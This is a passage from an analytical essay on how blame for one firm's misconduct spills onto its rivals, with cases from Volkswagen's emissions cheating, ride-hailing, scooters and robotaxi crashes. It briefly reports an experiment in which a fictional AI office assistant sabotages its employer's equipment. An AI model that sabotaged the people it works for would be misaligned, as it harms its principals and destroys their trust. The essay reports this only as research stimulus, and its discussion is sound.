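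The trouble also outlives the firms that caused it. New firms arrive with clean records, but customers in the model can't tell them from older firms whose cheating hasn't been discovered. Even if every new opportunist behaved honestly, a clean-looking firm would be only 53% likely to be honest in the first period after the shock, and the figure wouldn't pass 75% until the seventh. Cheating still gains a new opportunist 15, while the trusted work it puts at risk is six periods away and worth only about 6.6 today, so the new opportunist cheats too. The number of cheats doesn't fall, the next newcomers meet the same suspicion, and each generation suffers for what Tirole calls "the original sin of their elders".

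In the example, a short crackdown doesn't repair this. Enforcement would have to make cheating unprofitable for four periods in a row before opportunists had reason to stay honest afterwards, and even then only if they expected each other to do the same. Tirole presents the difference between quick decline and slow recovery as a suggestive example rather than a general result.

Care declines here for a different reason than in norm erosion. Customers in the bad state mind cheating as much as before, but they suspect every firm, so firms get no reward for being careful. A careful firm then gets neither of the gains described earlier, because customers haven't lowered their expectations and don't see it as safer than its rivals.

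The lasting effect in the model depends on customers not knowing which members are new. That is plausible for thousands of officials or small traders, but much less so for five famous companies. Evidence of past cheating also never fades in the model, and Tirole suggests that forgetting could let a member return to honest behaviour.

A second version of the model covers groups that can expel members. Car buyers don't know who assembled their car, so they judge the brand. Workers take care because the firm may dismiss them if it catches them doing poor work. This threat works only while the job is worth keeping, and a job is worth less if the brand already has a bad name. Industry codes such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care are meant to create a similar kind of membership among firms. The other German carmakers couldn't expel Volkswagen from their group, because the group was defined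 by nationality.

### What the scandal cost other German carmakers

On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting nearly 500,000 diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

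Volkswagen only partly fits the label of reckless firm, because it took its risks in secret. The public couldn't get used to cheating it didn't know about, so rivals had no weakened norms to exploit. That makes the scandal a fairly clean test of blame spillover, with a precise starting date.

Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated the scandal's effect on the other German manufacturers, which in the United States meant BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart. One method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in these brands' sales after the scandal with the change for non-German brands. This removes the effect of anything that affected all carmakers alike, such as fuel prices. The other method, a model of demand, infers from people's purchases how much they value a car's features and its maker, so it can express a loss of reputation in dollars.

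The spillover lowered buyers' valuation of the other German manufacturers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and reduced these manufacturers' annual sales by 34.6%. That percentage is measured against an estimate of what they would have sold without the damage to their reputation, not against the previous year's sales.

An earlier version of the study found that damage to reputation was the main cause of the losses. It also found that a move away from diesel engines, which BMW and Mercedes-Benz also sold, added to the losses, while customers leaving Volkswagen offset part of them. Bachmann and colleagues also examined internet searches and the tone of social media posts, and the results support their view that people thought less of German carmakers in general. The car-recall research described earlier likewise found that spillover was more likely between brands from the same country.

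Non-German carmakers probably gained some of the lost sales. A buyer who no longer wanted a BMW had to choose another make, keep an old car or do without, and many of the other makes were Japanese, American or Korean. Comparing German and non-German brands can't show how large this gain was, because it measures only the gap between their sales. If 100 buyers switched from BMW to Lexus, the gap would widen by 200 cars, although BMW had lost only 100. The comparison alone could therefore exaggerate the German losses, so it helps to have a model of demand as well.

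BMW and Mercedes-Benz were German like Volkswagen, but as luxury brands they were not the obvious alternatives to its cars. Most of the diesels Volkswagen sold in America were mid-priced cars such as the Jetta, and their buyers were probably more likely to consider a Honda than a Mercedes. The study of accounting scandals in the software industry described earlier found that the rivals who gained were those whose products could replace the offender's.

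Volkswagen's German rivals had benefited for decades from being German. INSEAD Knowledge notes that national chambers of commerce often help companies enter foreign markets by advertising a country's products together, and advises firms that have long shared a reputation in this way to prepare for the damage if something goes wrong.

It is less clear that these firms were careful. In 2020 Daimler, the owner of Mercedes-Benz, agreed to a settlement worth about $1.5 billion, including $875 million in civil penalties, over American allegations that its diesels also had undisclosed emissions software. Buyers who grew suspicious of Mercedes-Benz in 2015 had no evidence against it, but their suspicion was not absurd, because companies in the same country may share suppliers, engineers and habits. One firm's misconduct can therefore be information about another, and spillover is unfair to a careful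 firm only to the extent that it exceeds what that information justifies.

### What makes outsiders treat firms as one group

Blame spread between the German carmakers because they shared a nationality, and sharing a technology may be enough for it to spread between makers of AI. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on how people react when a government's algorithm fails. In the first three, people read a news article about serious mistakes in welfare payments or fraud checks. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistakes, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, doing similar work for a different government was to make mistakes.

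People expected a second algorithm to fail more than they expected a second person to. The averages were 4.81 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the person in a nationally representative American sample, and 5.30 and 4.78 among people who worked or had trained in technology. These differences are modest, about a third of a standard deviation. The algorithms served different governments and did not necessarily have anything in common.

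To find the reason, researchers in a fourth study told all 502 participants that between 35% and 40% of benefit calculations were wrong on average, so that they wouldn't assume computers make more mistakes. The gap between algorithms and people was still 0.67 points. Participants also rated how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing such work were to one another. The ratings were 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. Statistically, this perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67 points. Scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge made no significant difference, so educating the public about AI may do little to protect a careful company.

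Manoli and colleagues found a similar pattern for deliberate misconduct. Their two experiments on the office assistant that sabotaged its employer's equipment had 720 and 684 participants. People rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to do various immoral things. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the sabotage than after an ordinary working day. The last column, calculated from these averages, gives the group's increase as a percentage of the offender's.

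| Experiment | Group | Rise for the offender | Rise for the group | Group's rise as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| First | Human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| Second | AIs in general | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| Second | Humans in general | 2.88 | 0.10 | 3% |

The last column is a rough laboratory counterpart of s, although it measures opinions about a whole group rather than a particular rival's losses. In the first experiment, the misconduct explained about 13% of the variation in ratings of the group, and how far the blame spread did not differ statistically significantly between chatbots and human assistants. In the second, the spread of blame clearly differed between AIs and humans, but this difference explained only about 4% of the variation.

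Manoli and colleagues call the second result a double standard. The starting points complicate this, because people already had a fairly low opinion of humans, so AIs had more reputation to lose. After reading about an ordinary day, people rated how likely humans in general were to behave badly at 4.05, and AIs at 2.51. Even after the sabotage, they rated AIs in general at 3.61, so they still thought AIs less likely to behave badly than humans.

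Manoli and colleagues suspect that the human spillover disappeared because people see humanity as varied, but they did not test this. In the second experiment, they named the assistant, asked about a broader group, and had every participant rate both humans and AIs. Any of these changes could have stopped the human spillover, though none stopped the spillover among AIs.

Customers may also blame a company less when its AI was at fault. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research in which people reacted less negatively when a brand's algorithm caused harm than when human error did. If both patterns hold in real markets, an AI scandal would hurt the offender less than an ordinary scandal would and hurt its rivals more, so the careful firm would bear a larger share of the blame.

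### Copying a cheat from one's own group

Similarity may affect how firms behave as well as how outsiders judge them. The best-known experiment on this is by Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009), in *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*. They gave 141 Carnegie Mellon students five minutes to solve 20 number puzzles, too little time to finish, and paid them 50 cents for each one solved. In three of the four conditions, students reported their own scores after shredding their answers, so they could lie without being caught.

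In two of these conditions, an actor posing as a student stood up after about a minute, announced that he had solved everything, and left with the full $10. When he wore a plain T-shirt, 9 of 37 students (24%) also claimed a perfect score. When he wore the T-shirt of the rival University of Pittsburgh, 1 of 28 (4%) did. Average reported scores were higher with the plain T-shirt than without an actor, and lower with the Pittsburgh one. The chance of getting caught was the same in both conditions, so the students weren't only learning that cheating was safe.

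This experiment deserves less weight than the others. The four conditions shared only 12 sessions, so each result comes from a few rooms of students, who could also influence one another. In 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after an investigation into her work (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). The public allegations that prompted the investigation concerned other papers, and Gino denies any misconduct (Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025). But on Many Co-Authors' *Living #135*, a page that traces the data behind the paper, Ayal and Ariely both state that they never had the raw data and that no data for reproducing the results are available.

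Ayal cites later studies with similar findings. In one, by Vives, Cikara and FeldmanHall, people who saw a member of their own group behave immorally became more willing to do the same, as long as the behaviour wasn't too extreme, while those who saw an outsider do it behaved better. The general idea therefore has some support that doesn't depend on the 2009 data, though experiments with students and T-shirts are very different from product launches by companies.

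If it does apply to companies, a firm that sees a reckless rival as one of its own kind is more likely to copy the rival and to share the blame. A firm that defines itself against the rival would be less exposed to blame, but it would also be slower to take advantage of the safety norms the rival weakens, and so would gain less from them.

### How far a careful firm can lower its share

A firm can try to persuade people that it is different from its disgraced rival. In another of Longoni and colleagues' studies, with 403 participants, some people read that the failing algorithm belonged to a varied group whose members had little in common. This eliminated the extra spillover among algorithms. But participants were given that statement as a neutral fact, and a company that says the same about itself has an obvious motive. BMW stated within a week of the accusation against Volkswagen that it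 did not manipulate emissions tests, and the spillover still happened.

Evidence that outsiders can check should work better than denials. In Tirole's model, such evidence raises x. A firm that opens its records to independent inspectors lets customers judge it on its own conduct, even if they distrust the rest of the industry. Regulators can provide such evidence for a whole industry. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the Environmental Protection Agency told all carmakers that it would add new tests to catch hidden software. The extra testing burdened firms that had done nothing wrong, which was itself a small spillover, but it also gave them a way to prove their innocence.

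A firm can also stop relying on a shared label, though it then loses any benefit the label brought. BMW could have advertised its own engineering instead of Germany's, but it would still have been a German company. An AI company has a similar problem if the public sees AI as a single thing. A distinctive name may not solve it, since people in Manoli and colleagues' second experiment blamed AIs in general for what an assistant with its own name had done. Surveys after robotaxi crashes test whether the public separates companies any better when the accidents are real.

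## Ride-hailing and scooters: waiting for a rival to break the rules

Unlike Volkswagen, which cheated in secret, Sidecar and Lyft openly broke the rules on carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2012, so Uber could watch what happened to them. In 2018, three scooter companies launched in the same city without permission. That time, the city gave the permits to two other companies that had waited.

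### Why Uber held back

In California, cities regulate taxis and the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates limousines, which passengers must book in advance. Uber began in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab, an app for booking licensed limousines. That October, the city's transport agency ordered it to stop because it looked like a taxi company. The CPUC did the same because the company, unlike its drivers, had no permit. Uber dropped "Cab" from its name and carried on. *How cities use regulation for innovation* (Flores and Rayle, 2017) found no evidence that the CPUC enforced its order.

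Sidecar opened to the public in June 2012 and Lyft in August. They went further than Uber by letting people with no commercial licence carry passengers in their own cars. Executives at both companies had studied the rules and concluded that complying would ruin the business. The companies claimed a legal exemption meant for carpooling and called their fares "donations". Neither the city nor the state regulators accepted this argument.

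Uber first demanded that the CPUC shut down its new rivals. When the CPUC did not act at once, Uber added a cheaper service called UberX in July 2012. Flores and Rayle treat this as the moment Uber joined in, but UberX probably relied on licensed drivers for several more months. As late as 31 January 2013, the CPUC (2013) wrote that Uber might decide to use unlicensed drivers. The Next Web's *After agreement with regulators, Uber to onboard more drivers* (2013) reported in late February that the company was recruiting them.

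On this evidence, Uber was the careful firm in San Francisco for about eight months. Its caution was mainly about the law. The Next Web's *Uber stands up to resistant ridesharing regulators* (2013) quotes the company explaining that it had stayed out because drivers risked fines or criminal charges.

### From fines to permits

On 23 August 2012, the CPUC's enforcement division ordered Sidecar and Lyft to stop operating. Each further day of violations could bring a fine of up to $5,000, three months in jail, or both. Both companies ignored the order and kept raising money from investors. In November the division fined Sidecar, Lyft and Uber $20,000 each.

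Uber got little credit for using licensed drivers, since it was fined as much as the other two companies. The CPUC (2012) accused all three of the same four violations, such as having no proof of liability insurance on file. Under the payoff rule, Uber's share of the penalty was one third. Only part of that share can count as blame spillover, because Uber had been operating without a company permit since 2010.

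The penalties didn't last. On 20 December, the CPUC began work on rules for the new services, which it said were not meant to stifle innovation. On 30 January 2013, it announced an agreement that let Lyft operate while it worked on the rules, and Uber's agreement followed a day later. The companies had to prove that they were insured and check drivers' criminal and driving records, although some of these terms would apply to Uber only if it used unlicensed drivers. In return, the CPUC suspended its orders and fines. It also reached a settlement with Sidecar.

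Both Lyft and Uber used the agreements to expand. Lyft opened in Los Angeles on 31 January, according to The Next Web's *Lyft expands to LA after interim agreement with California regulators* (2013). *How Ridesourcing went from ‘Rogue’ to Mainstream in San Francisco* (Flores Dewey and Rayle, 2016), a longer draft of the same case study, reports that Uber took its rivals' agreements to mean that drivers no longer needed a commercial licence. This is a clear erosion gain, because Uber had held back from using drivers without commercial licences until its rivals got the regulator to tolerate the practice, and then adopted it within a month.

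On 19 September 2013, the CPUC adopted 28 rules for what it called transportation network companies. Each company needed a permit but could sign up any number of drivers, who did not need permits of their own.

Sidecar and Lyft's persistence only partly explains this outcome. Flores and Rayle give most of the credit to two politically minded officials. San Francisco's mayor, Ed Lee, wanted technology jobs after a recession and kept the city's transport agency from enforcing taxi law against the companies. The CPUC's president, Michael Peevey, guided his agency towards legalisation. Taxis were also notoriously scarce, and a 2001 study found that people who phoned for a cab had only a 40% chance of getting one. In the economic model of stigma described earlier, people become bolder when they learn that others share their views, but many San Franciscans had wanted something like Lyft before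 it existed. A violation that harmed more people than it served might not have won the same tolerance.

### Uber's white paper

Uber published its policy on 12 April 2013, the same week as a CPUC workshop on the new rules. It was already using unlicensed drivers in California, so the 30-day rule mattered mostly outside the state. Lyft had opened in Seattle on 11 April.

Uber began *Principled Innovation* (2013) by complaining that most cities had chosen not to enforce their rules, which had resulted in "one-sided competition which Uber has not engaged in to its own disadvantage". Uber thought Lyft and Sidecar were betting that Uber, as the market leader, would be too worried about regulators to follow them, and that regulators would fail to stop them before they had a critical mass of public support. Uber could prove the first bet wrong by entering the market. If the second was right, Uber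 would only lose customers by waiting longer.

The company presented this as the fair-minded choice, saying it could instead have tried to "use regulation to thwart our competitors". It had tried that the year before, when it asked the CPUC to shut those competitors down.

The test for "tacit approval" was also easier to pass than it sounds, because it counted only enforcement against "transportation providers", which in the white paper means drivers. The CPUC's orders and fines in 2012 were against companies. Read literally, the test would have treated Sidecar's service as approved 30 days after its launch, despite the order to stop and the $20,000 fine.

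Thirty days is also very little time for a regulator. By Uber's definition, an agency that took longer than that to study a new service before acting would have approved it. The CPUC issued its first order about two months after Sidecar's launch and took nine months to write its rules, roughly half the usual time according to Flores Dewey and Rayle.

The test also doesn't cover partial enforcement. Uber would enter if there had been no "direct enforcement" and stay out if enforcement had been "clear and consistent". If a city fined a few drivers and then stopped, Uber would presumably decide for itself how to interpret that.

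Uber promised insurance and background checks where regulators had left the rules unclear. These promises had substance, since the CPUC later adopted the same minimum of $1 million in cover per incident. But they came with large savings. The Next Web reported that new drivers could start within 24 hours without buying commercial insurance or paying for a licence.

Uber also tried to use its safeguards to gain from a contrast with less careful firms. When the CPUC published its draft rules in July, Uber claimed in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) that UberX had taken such precautions "from the start". But in its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013), the CPUC applauded Lyft as the only one of these companies to accept that the industry needed some overarching rules, whereas Uber had argued that the CPUC had no authority over it. Lyft had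 been one of the first two firms to break the rules, and it apparently won this praise because it was easier to work with.

### Did the safety norm fall?

The four violations from November 2012 offer a rough before-and-after comparison.

| Violation in November 2012 | Rule from September 2013 |
|---|---|
| No proof of liability insurance on file | At least $1 million of cover per incident, a stricter requirement than for limousines |
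| No proof of workers' compensation insurance for drivers | No such requirement; the CPUC declined to decide whether drivers were employees |
| Drivers not enrolled in a state programme that reports driving offences | Companies must join; until the programme accepts their drivers, they check driving records themselves every quarter |
| No drug testing before hiring, and no enrolment in a testing programme | A zero-tolerance policy, with drivers suspended after a passenger complains |

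The CPUC raised the standard for liability insurance but dropped or softened the requirements on workers' compensation and drug testing. It also stopped requiring a commercial licence, the main change the companies had wanted. California therefore lowered only some of its safety standards.

People disagreed at the time about what to compare the interim agreements with. The SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, compared them with the existing limousine rules and called them "a weakened halfway form of charter-party regulation". A taxi drivers' group warned of a race to the bottom, because professional drivers would move to the service with the lowest costs. The CPUC replied that the agreements were a first step towards regulation. That is fair if the starting point is the summer of 2012, when Sidecar and Lyft were carrying passengers under no rules that they recognised. But those conditions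 existed only because the companies had ignored the law, and almost any new rule will look like an improvement if a regulator compares it with the violation.

The new rules required insurance while a driver was providing the service, but did not make clear whether that included waiting for a booking. On New Year's Eve 2013, an UberX driver who was logged in to the app but had no passenger hit and killed a six-year-old girl. Uber's policy met the CPUC's requirements but did not cover the accident, as Flores Dewey and Rayle recount. In September 2014 the state legislature extended the requirement to any time a driver has the app open.

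Uber's older limousine business gained nothing from the new rules and took on a small burden. The CPUC put off deciding how to regulate that business, but gave Uber 30 days to prove that its limousine rides also had $1 million of insurance.

### How well Uber fits the pattern

Waiting did Uber little lasting harm. By June 2015 it offered rides with unlicensed drivers in 300 cities worldwide, while Lyft operated in 60 American cities and Sidecar in 10, according to Flores Dewey and Rayle. Sidecar, which had launched first, stopped carrying passengers at the end of that year. But Uber had an established app, many regular customers and far more money than its rivals. A smaller firm that waited eight months might not have recovered.

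Uber's timing fits the pattern, but the company is a weaker example of a firm that cared more about safety. Uber said it waited because it risked prosecution, and in 2010 it had ignored an order to stop. In Tirole's model, Uber looks like an opportunist, a firm that follows the rules only while that benefits it.

Uber's later record supports this reading. In January 2016, the CPUC (2016) held an Uber subsidiary in contempt and fined it $7.6 million for failing to report data that the 2013 rules required. At the end of that year, Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without the required state permit. The CPUC's *Resolution TEB-001* (2026) concerns a settlement with Uber over the 19-point vehicle inspections, which the 2013 rules also required.

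Uber had asked for enforcement in June 2012. If it was an opportunist, it would probably have stayed with licensed drivers if the regulator, the CPUC, had stopped Sidecar and Lyft that summer. Lax enforcement helped the firms that broke the rules and also led a larger one to conclude that compliance was a mistake.

### The scooter permits of 2018

In late March 2018, the companies Bird, Lime and Spin put electric scooters for hire on San Francisco's pavements without asking the city. No permit for such a business existed yet. Residents complained about scooters blocking the pavement and people riding on it, and city workers began impounding them. In mid-April, the city attorney ordered the companies to stop operating unlawfully. The city's legislature then passed a law requiring permits, and the companies had to take their scooters off the streets by 4 June.

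Twelve companies applied to join San Francisco's one-year scooter trial. The city's transport agency could issue up to five permits, but on 30 August it chose only Scoot and Skip. Each could put out 625 scooters from 15 October. Scoot already rented out electric mopeds in San Francisco, and Skip ran scooters in Washington, DC, with that city's permission. Neither had joined the unauthorised launch in the spring.

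The agency said it chose the two companies for the strength of their plans for safety, accountability and access across the city, including for disabled people and poorer neighbourhoods. Lime objected that the city had picked inexperienced operators, but it failed to persuade a court to delay the programme.

Many people saw the decision as a reward for good behaviour, but the result alone is weak evidence of that. Nine of the twelve applicants had not taken part in the unauthorised launch. If the agency had chosen two applicants at random, the chance that both would come from those nine would have been (9 × 8) / (12 × 11), or about 55%. Waiting was also far from enough, because seven of the nine got nothing. They included Lyft and Uber's bicycle and scooter company, Jump, both of which had waited for permission this time.

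It is clearer that launching early brought Bird, Lime and Spin no advantage in the first round. They lost the customers they had won in the spring and had to stay out of the city's scooter market for a year while Scoot and Skip had it to themselves. The three companies' conduct may have helped create this opening, since the outcry over their spring launch led the city to limit the number of operators. If so, Scoot and Skip benefited from a contrast gain in which the city, rather than customers, chose the safer-looking firms.

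The gain was short-lived. Bird bought Scoot in June 2019. When the city awarded the next round of permits that September, it chose Lime, Spin, Jump and Scoot, and Skip lost its place. By October 2019, all three companies that had launched without permission were back in San Francisco. Bird returned through Scoot, which had earlier beaten it to a permit.

### Why the two cases ended differently

The CPUC offered a permit to any company that met its rules, which did not limit the number of cars. Sidecar and Lyft could keep the customers they had won illegally, and Uber could join them on the same terms. A company that had waited got the erosion gain but no credit for its patience. In 2018 the city made scooter permits scarce, so granting one to a company could mean denying one to a competitor. It also required permission and removed the scooters of companies that lacked it, so the careful firms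 had no weakened norm to exploit but could win the contrast gain.

The ride-hailing companies also benefited from having more time. Sidecar had been operating for seven months when the CPUC suspended its penalties, and by then the companies could ask thousands of passengers and drivers to sign petitions. The scooter companies had to clear the streets after little more than two months. Rules were also easier to enforce against scooters, because city workers can load a scooter left on the pavement onto a truck, while an unlicensed driver's car is hard to tell from any other.

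The politics had changed too. In 2012 the mayor kept the city's transport agency out of the dispute, but in 2018 the agency ran the permit scheme. By then city officials had lived for several years with the results of a ride-hailing decision they had little control over, which probably made them less patient with another uninvited launch.

A firm deciding whether to wait has to guess what the regulator will do. If it expects the violation to become legal for everyone, its best plan is to follow as soon as the risk of punishment has passed, as Uber did. If it expects a limited number of permits, it has a reason to stay out and build a good record. Limiting permits gives firms a stronger incentive to be careful, but only if the reward is large enough to justify the wait. Scoot and Skip had one protected year, and Bird could afford to buy its way back into the market before it ended.

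## Robotaxi crashes at Uber and Cruise, and what followed for their rivals

In December 2016, California stopped Uber's unauthorised self-driving tests in San Francisco. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where a 2015 executive order let companies test them without applying for permission. In March 2018, one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was testing more cautiously than Uber at the time, in at least one respect. But by 2023, when Cruise had its own serious crash, it was reckless compared with its main rival, Waymo.

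### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, so the car was not yet a robotaxi. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, reconstructed what went wrong.

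According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at various points as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid her. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could lessen a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was watching a television show on her phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

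The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed an inadequate safety culture at Uber. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It turned off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It had no safety division or formal safety plan. Managers seldom checked the video recordings of operators, even though the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

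Uber took more risk than some competitors by using smaller crews. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise and others put two people in each car. It is harder to tell whether Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was more careful than Uber. In late 2017 it began testing some cars in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat. This was more careful only if its software was much better than Uber's, which outsiders had little means of checking. Companies could voluntarily send the federal government a report on their safety practices, but only 16 had done so by the time of the NTSB's report, although California alone had given testing permits to 62.

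Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its right to test in the state a week later. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. By then it had resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Uber sold its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora, in December 2020.

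### What the Tempe crash did to Uber's rivals

Several companies paused their tests. Toyota worried about how the news would affect its test drivers. The chipmaker Nvidia, one of Uber's suppliers, wanted to learn from the crash before resuming. Two Boston start-ups, nuTonomy and Optimus Ride, stopped at the city's request. Choi and colleagues' model would predict a pause like Nvidia's from a firm whose technology resembles the technology that failed. The Boston pauses are closer to blame spillover, because the city had no specific evidence against either start-up.

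Waymo instead openly tried to gain from the contrast with Uber. Within a week of the crash, its chief executive, John Krafcik, told a convention of car dealers he was confident that Waymo's technology would have handled the situation. A few days later, the company announced plans to buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars for its robotaxi service.

The best evidence on whether the public made the same distinction comes from surveys by AAA, the American motoring organisation, which asked drivers whether they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December (Korosec, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, 2018). In April 2018, the month after the crash, it was 73% (AAA, *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips*, 2018). Among millennials, who had been the keenest on the technology,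 it rose from 49% to 64%. A year later the overall share was still 71%, according to The Drive.

The April survey covered just over 1,000 adults. If the December survey was about as large, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four points, so the ten-point rise was probably real. But it can't be attributed to Uber alone, because a driver also died that March in a Tesla using driver assistance, and Claims Journal's *Robot Ride Fears Escalate Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths* (2018) reports that AAA blamed both crashes for the loss of trust.

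These figures fit the laboratory finding that people generalise from one AI to others. They don't show whether anyone thought Waymo safer than Uber, because AAA asked about self-driving cars as a whole. They also don't measure lost sales. Hardly anyone could book a driverless ride in 2018, so Waymo had few customers to lose. It still opened a commercial service near Phoenix that December, at first mostly with staff behind the wheel.

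Uber's crash didn't lead regulators to expect less care. Arizona kept the same loose rules it had before, so Uber's rivals gained no new freedom. The NTSB complained that other developers could still test there exactly as Uber had. By the standard of Uber's 2013 white paper, Arizona's inaction might count as tacit approval.

Pennsylvania became stricter, and officials there told the NTSB that Uber's testing had strongly influenced the guidance they published in July 2018. Under that guidance, companies testing above 25 miles per hour had to put two people in each car or give a single operator enhanced training. Permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state obtained one and used two people per car. California began allowing tests without a human in the car in April 2018, but it had approved that change before Uber's crash. By January 2019, Waymo was the only company with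 a permit for such tests.

Waymo may have benefited from the contrast with Uber, though there is little direct evidence that it did, and it gained nothing visible from weaker safety norms. It also had one fewer competitor for a time, and then permanently after Uber sold its self-driving unit. By 2023, Uber was offering its customers rides in Waymo's cars.

### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission authorised both Cruise and Waymo to expand in the city. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived, and SFist (2024) reported that Cruise paid her $8 million in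 a settlement.

Early news stories left out the other driver, who had fled. Cruise's leaders focused on correcting this and showed journalists a video that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. At those briefings, staff tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but the internet connection was poor and regulators may not have seen that part. In the meetings with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

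These details come from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The investigators reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors. They blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the company had set out to deceive anyone. Cruise and General Motors had hired the firm, and it interviewed none of the regulators. Its conclusion about deception became harder to accept in November 2024, when Cruise took responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, explains that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on the day of the briefing, but omitted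 the dragging from its written report that day and did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash.

Quinn Emanuel did not examine whether the cars were safe, but Cruise's recall notice described one safety problem. The software mistook the impact for a collision with the side of the car, and it was designed to pull out of traffic after such a collision. Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless cars to change this.

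| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | Suspension of driverless permits from 24 October 2023 | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information |
| CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | A false report |

All three fines were for what Cruise told regulators, not for how its car drove. Two of them relied on a federal crash-reporting requirement that NHTSA introduced in 2021, after Uber's car had killed Herzberg.

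The fines totaled $2.1 million, tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. The suspension did much more damage. Three months before the crash, Cruise's chief executive had promised investors up to 14 cities and $1 billion in annual revenue by 2025. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

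The record supports calling Cruise reckless compared with Waymo, mainly because of its pace. Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* notes that Waymo tested for five years between its first driverless trip and its first paid driverless service. Cruise took less than a year. Waymo had also been in far fewer reported incidents, although the reporting was limited and safety experts criticised both companies' claims to be safer than human drivers. The DMV had shown some concern before October, asking Cruise in August 2023 to halve its San Francisco fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine.

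### Waymo's growth after Cruise's suspension

The DMV's order applied only to Cruise, KQED reported, so Waymo kept its permits. When Waymo asked to expand to Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco, the CPUC put the request on hold for further review, then approved it on 1 March 2024, five months after the crash. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco that June and in Los Angeles in November. In 2025 it began offering rides in Austin and Atlanta through Uber's app. By November 2025, its service area around San Francisco had grown from the city's 47 square miles to about 260 and reached San José.

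| Date | Weekly rides reported by Waymo |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | more than 10,000 |
| May 2024 | more than 50,000 |
| August 2024 | more than 100,000 |
| October 2024 | more than 150,000 |
| February 2025 | more than 200,000 |
| April 2025 | more than 250,000 |

Waymo's growth after the Cruise crash may owe little to Cruise's collapse. In May 2023, five months before the crash, Waymo said it aimed to carry ten times as many passengers by the following summer. It reached that level in August 2024, almost exactly on schedule. If Cruise's collapse had helped Waymo much, Waymo should have beaten its plan, unless the scandal also slowed it down by a similar amount.

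Cruise's absence probably helped Waymo in San Francisco, where Waymo became the only company selling driverless rides. Choi and colleagues' model includes the same kind of gain. But Waymo also succeeded in Los Angeles, where Cruise had never run a public service and so left no riders behind. This suggests that people wanted Waymo's product whether or not they had a disgraced competitor to compare it with.

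Waymo's growth may have been partly a result of Cruise's suspension, but it may also have helped make that suspension permanent. General Motors gave competition as one reason for leaving the robotaxi business, and by then Waymo was the main competitor.

The contrast between Waymo and Cruise probably mattered more to regulators than to passengers. The DMV and the CPUC could have frozen the whole industry, and Waymo's cleaner record gave them a reason not to. Other developers encouraged this view. Axios reported that they generally blamed Cruise for its own problems, saying it had expanded before its technology was ready. Krafcik, who had left Waymo by then, said there were "no shortcuts" to a safe launch.

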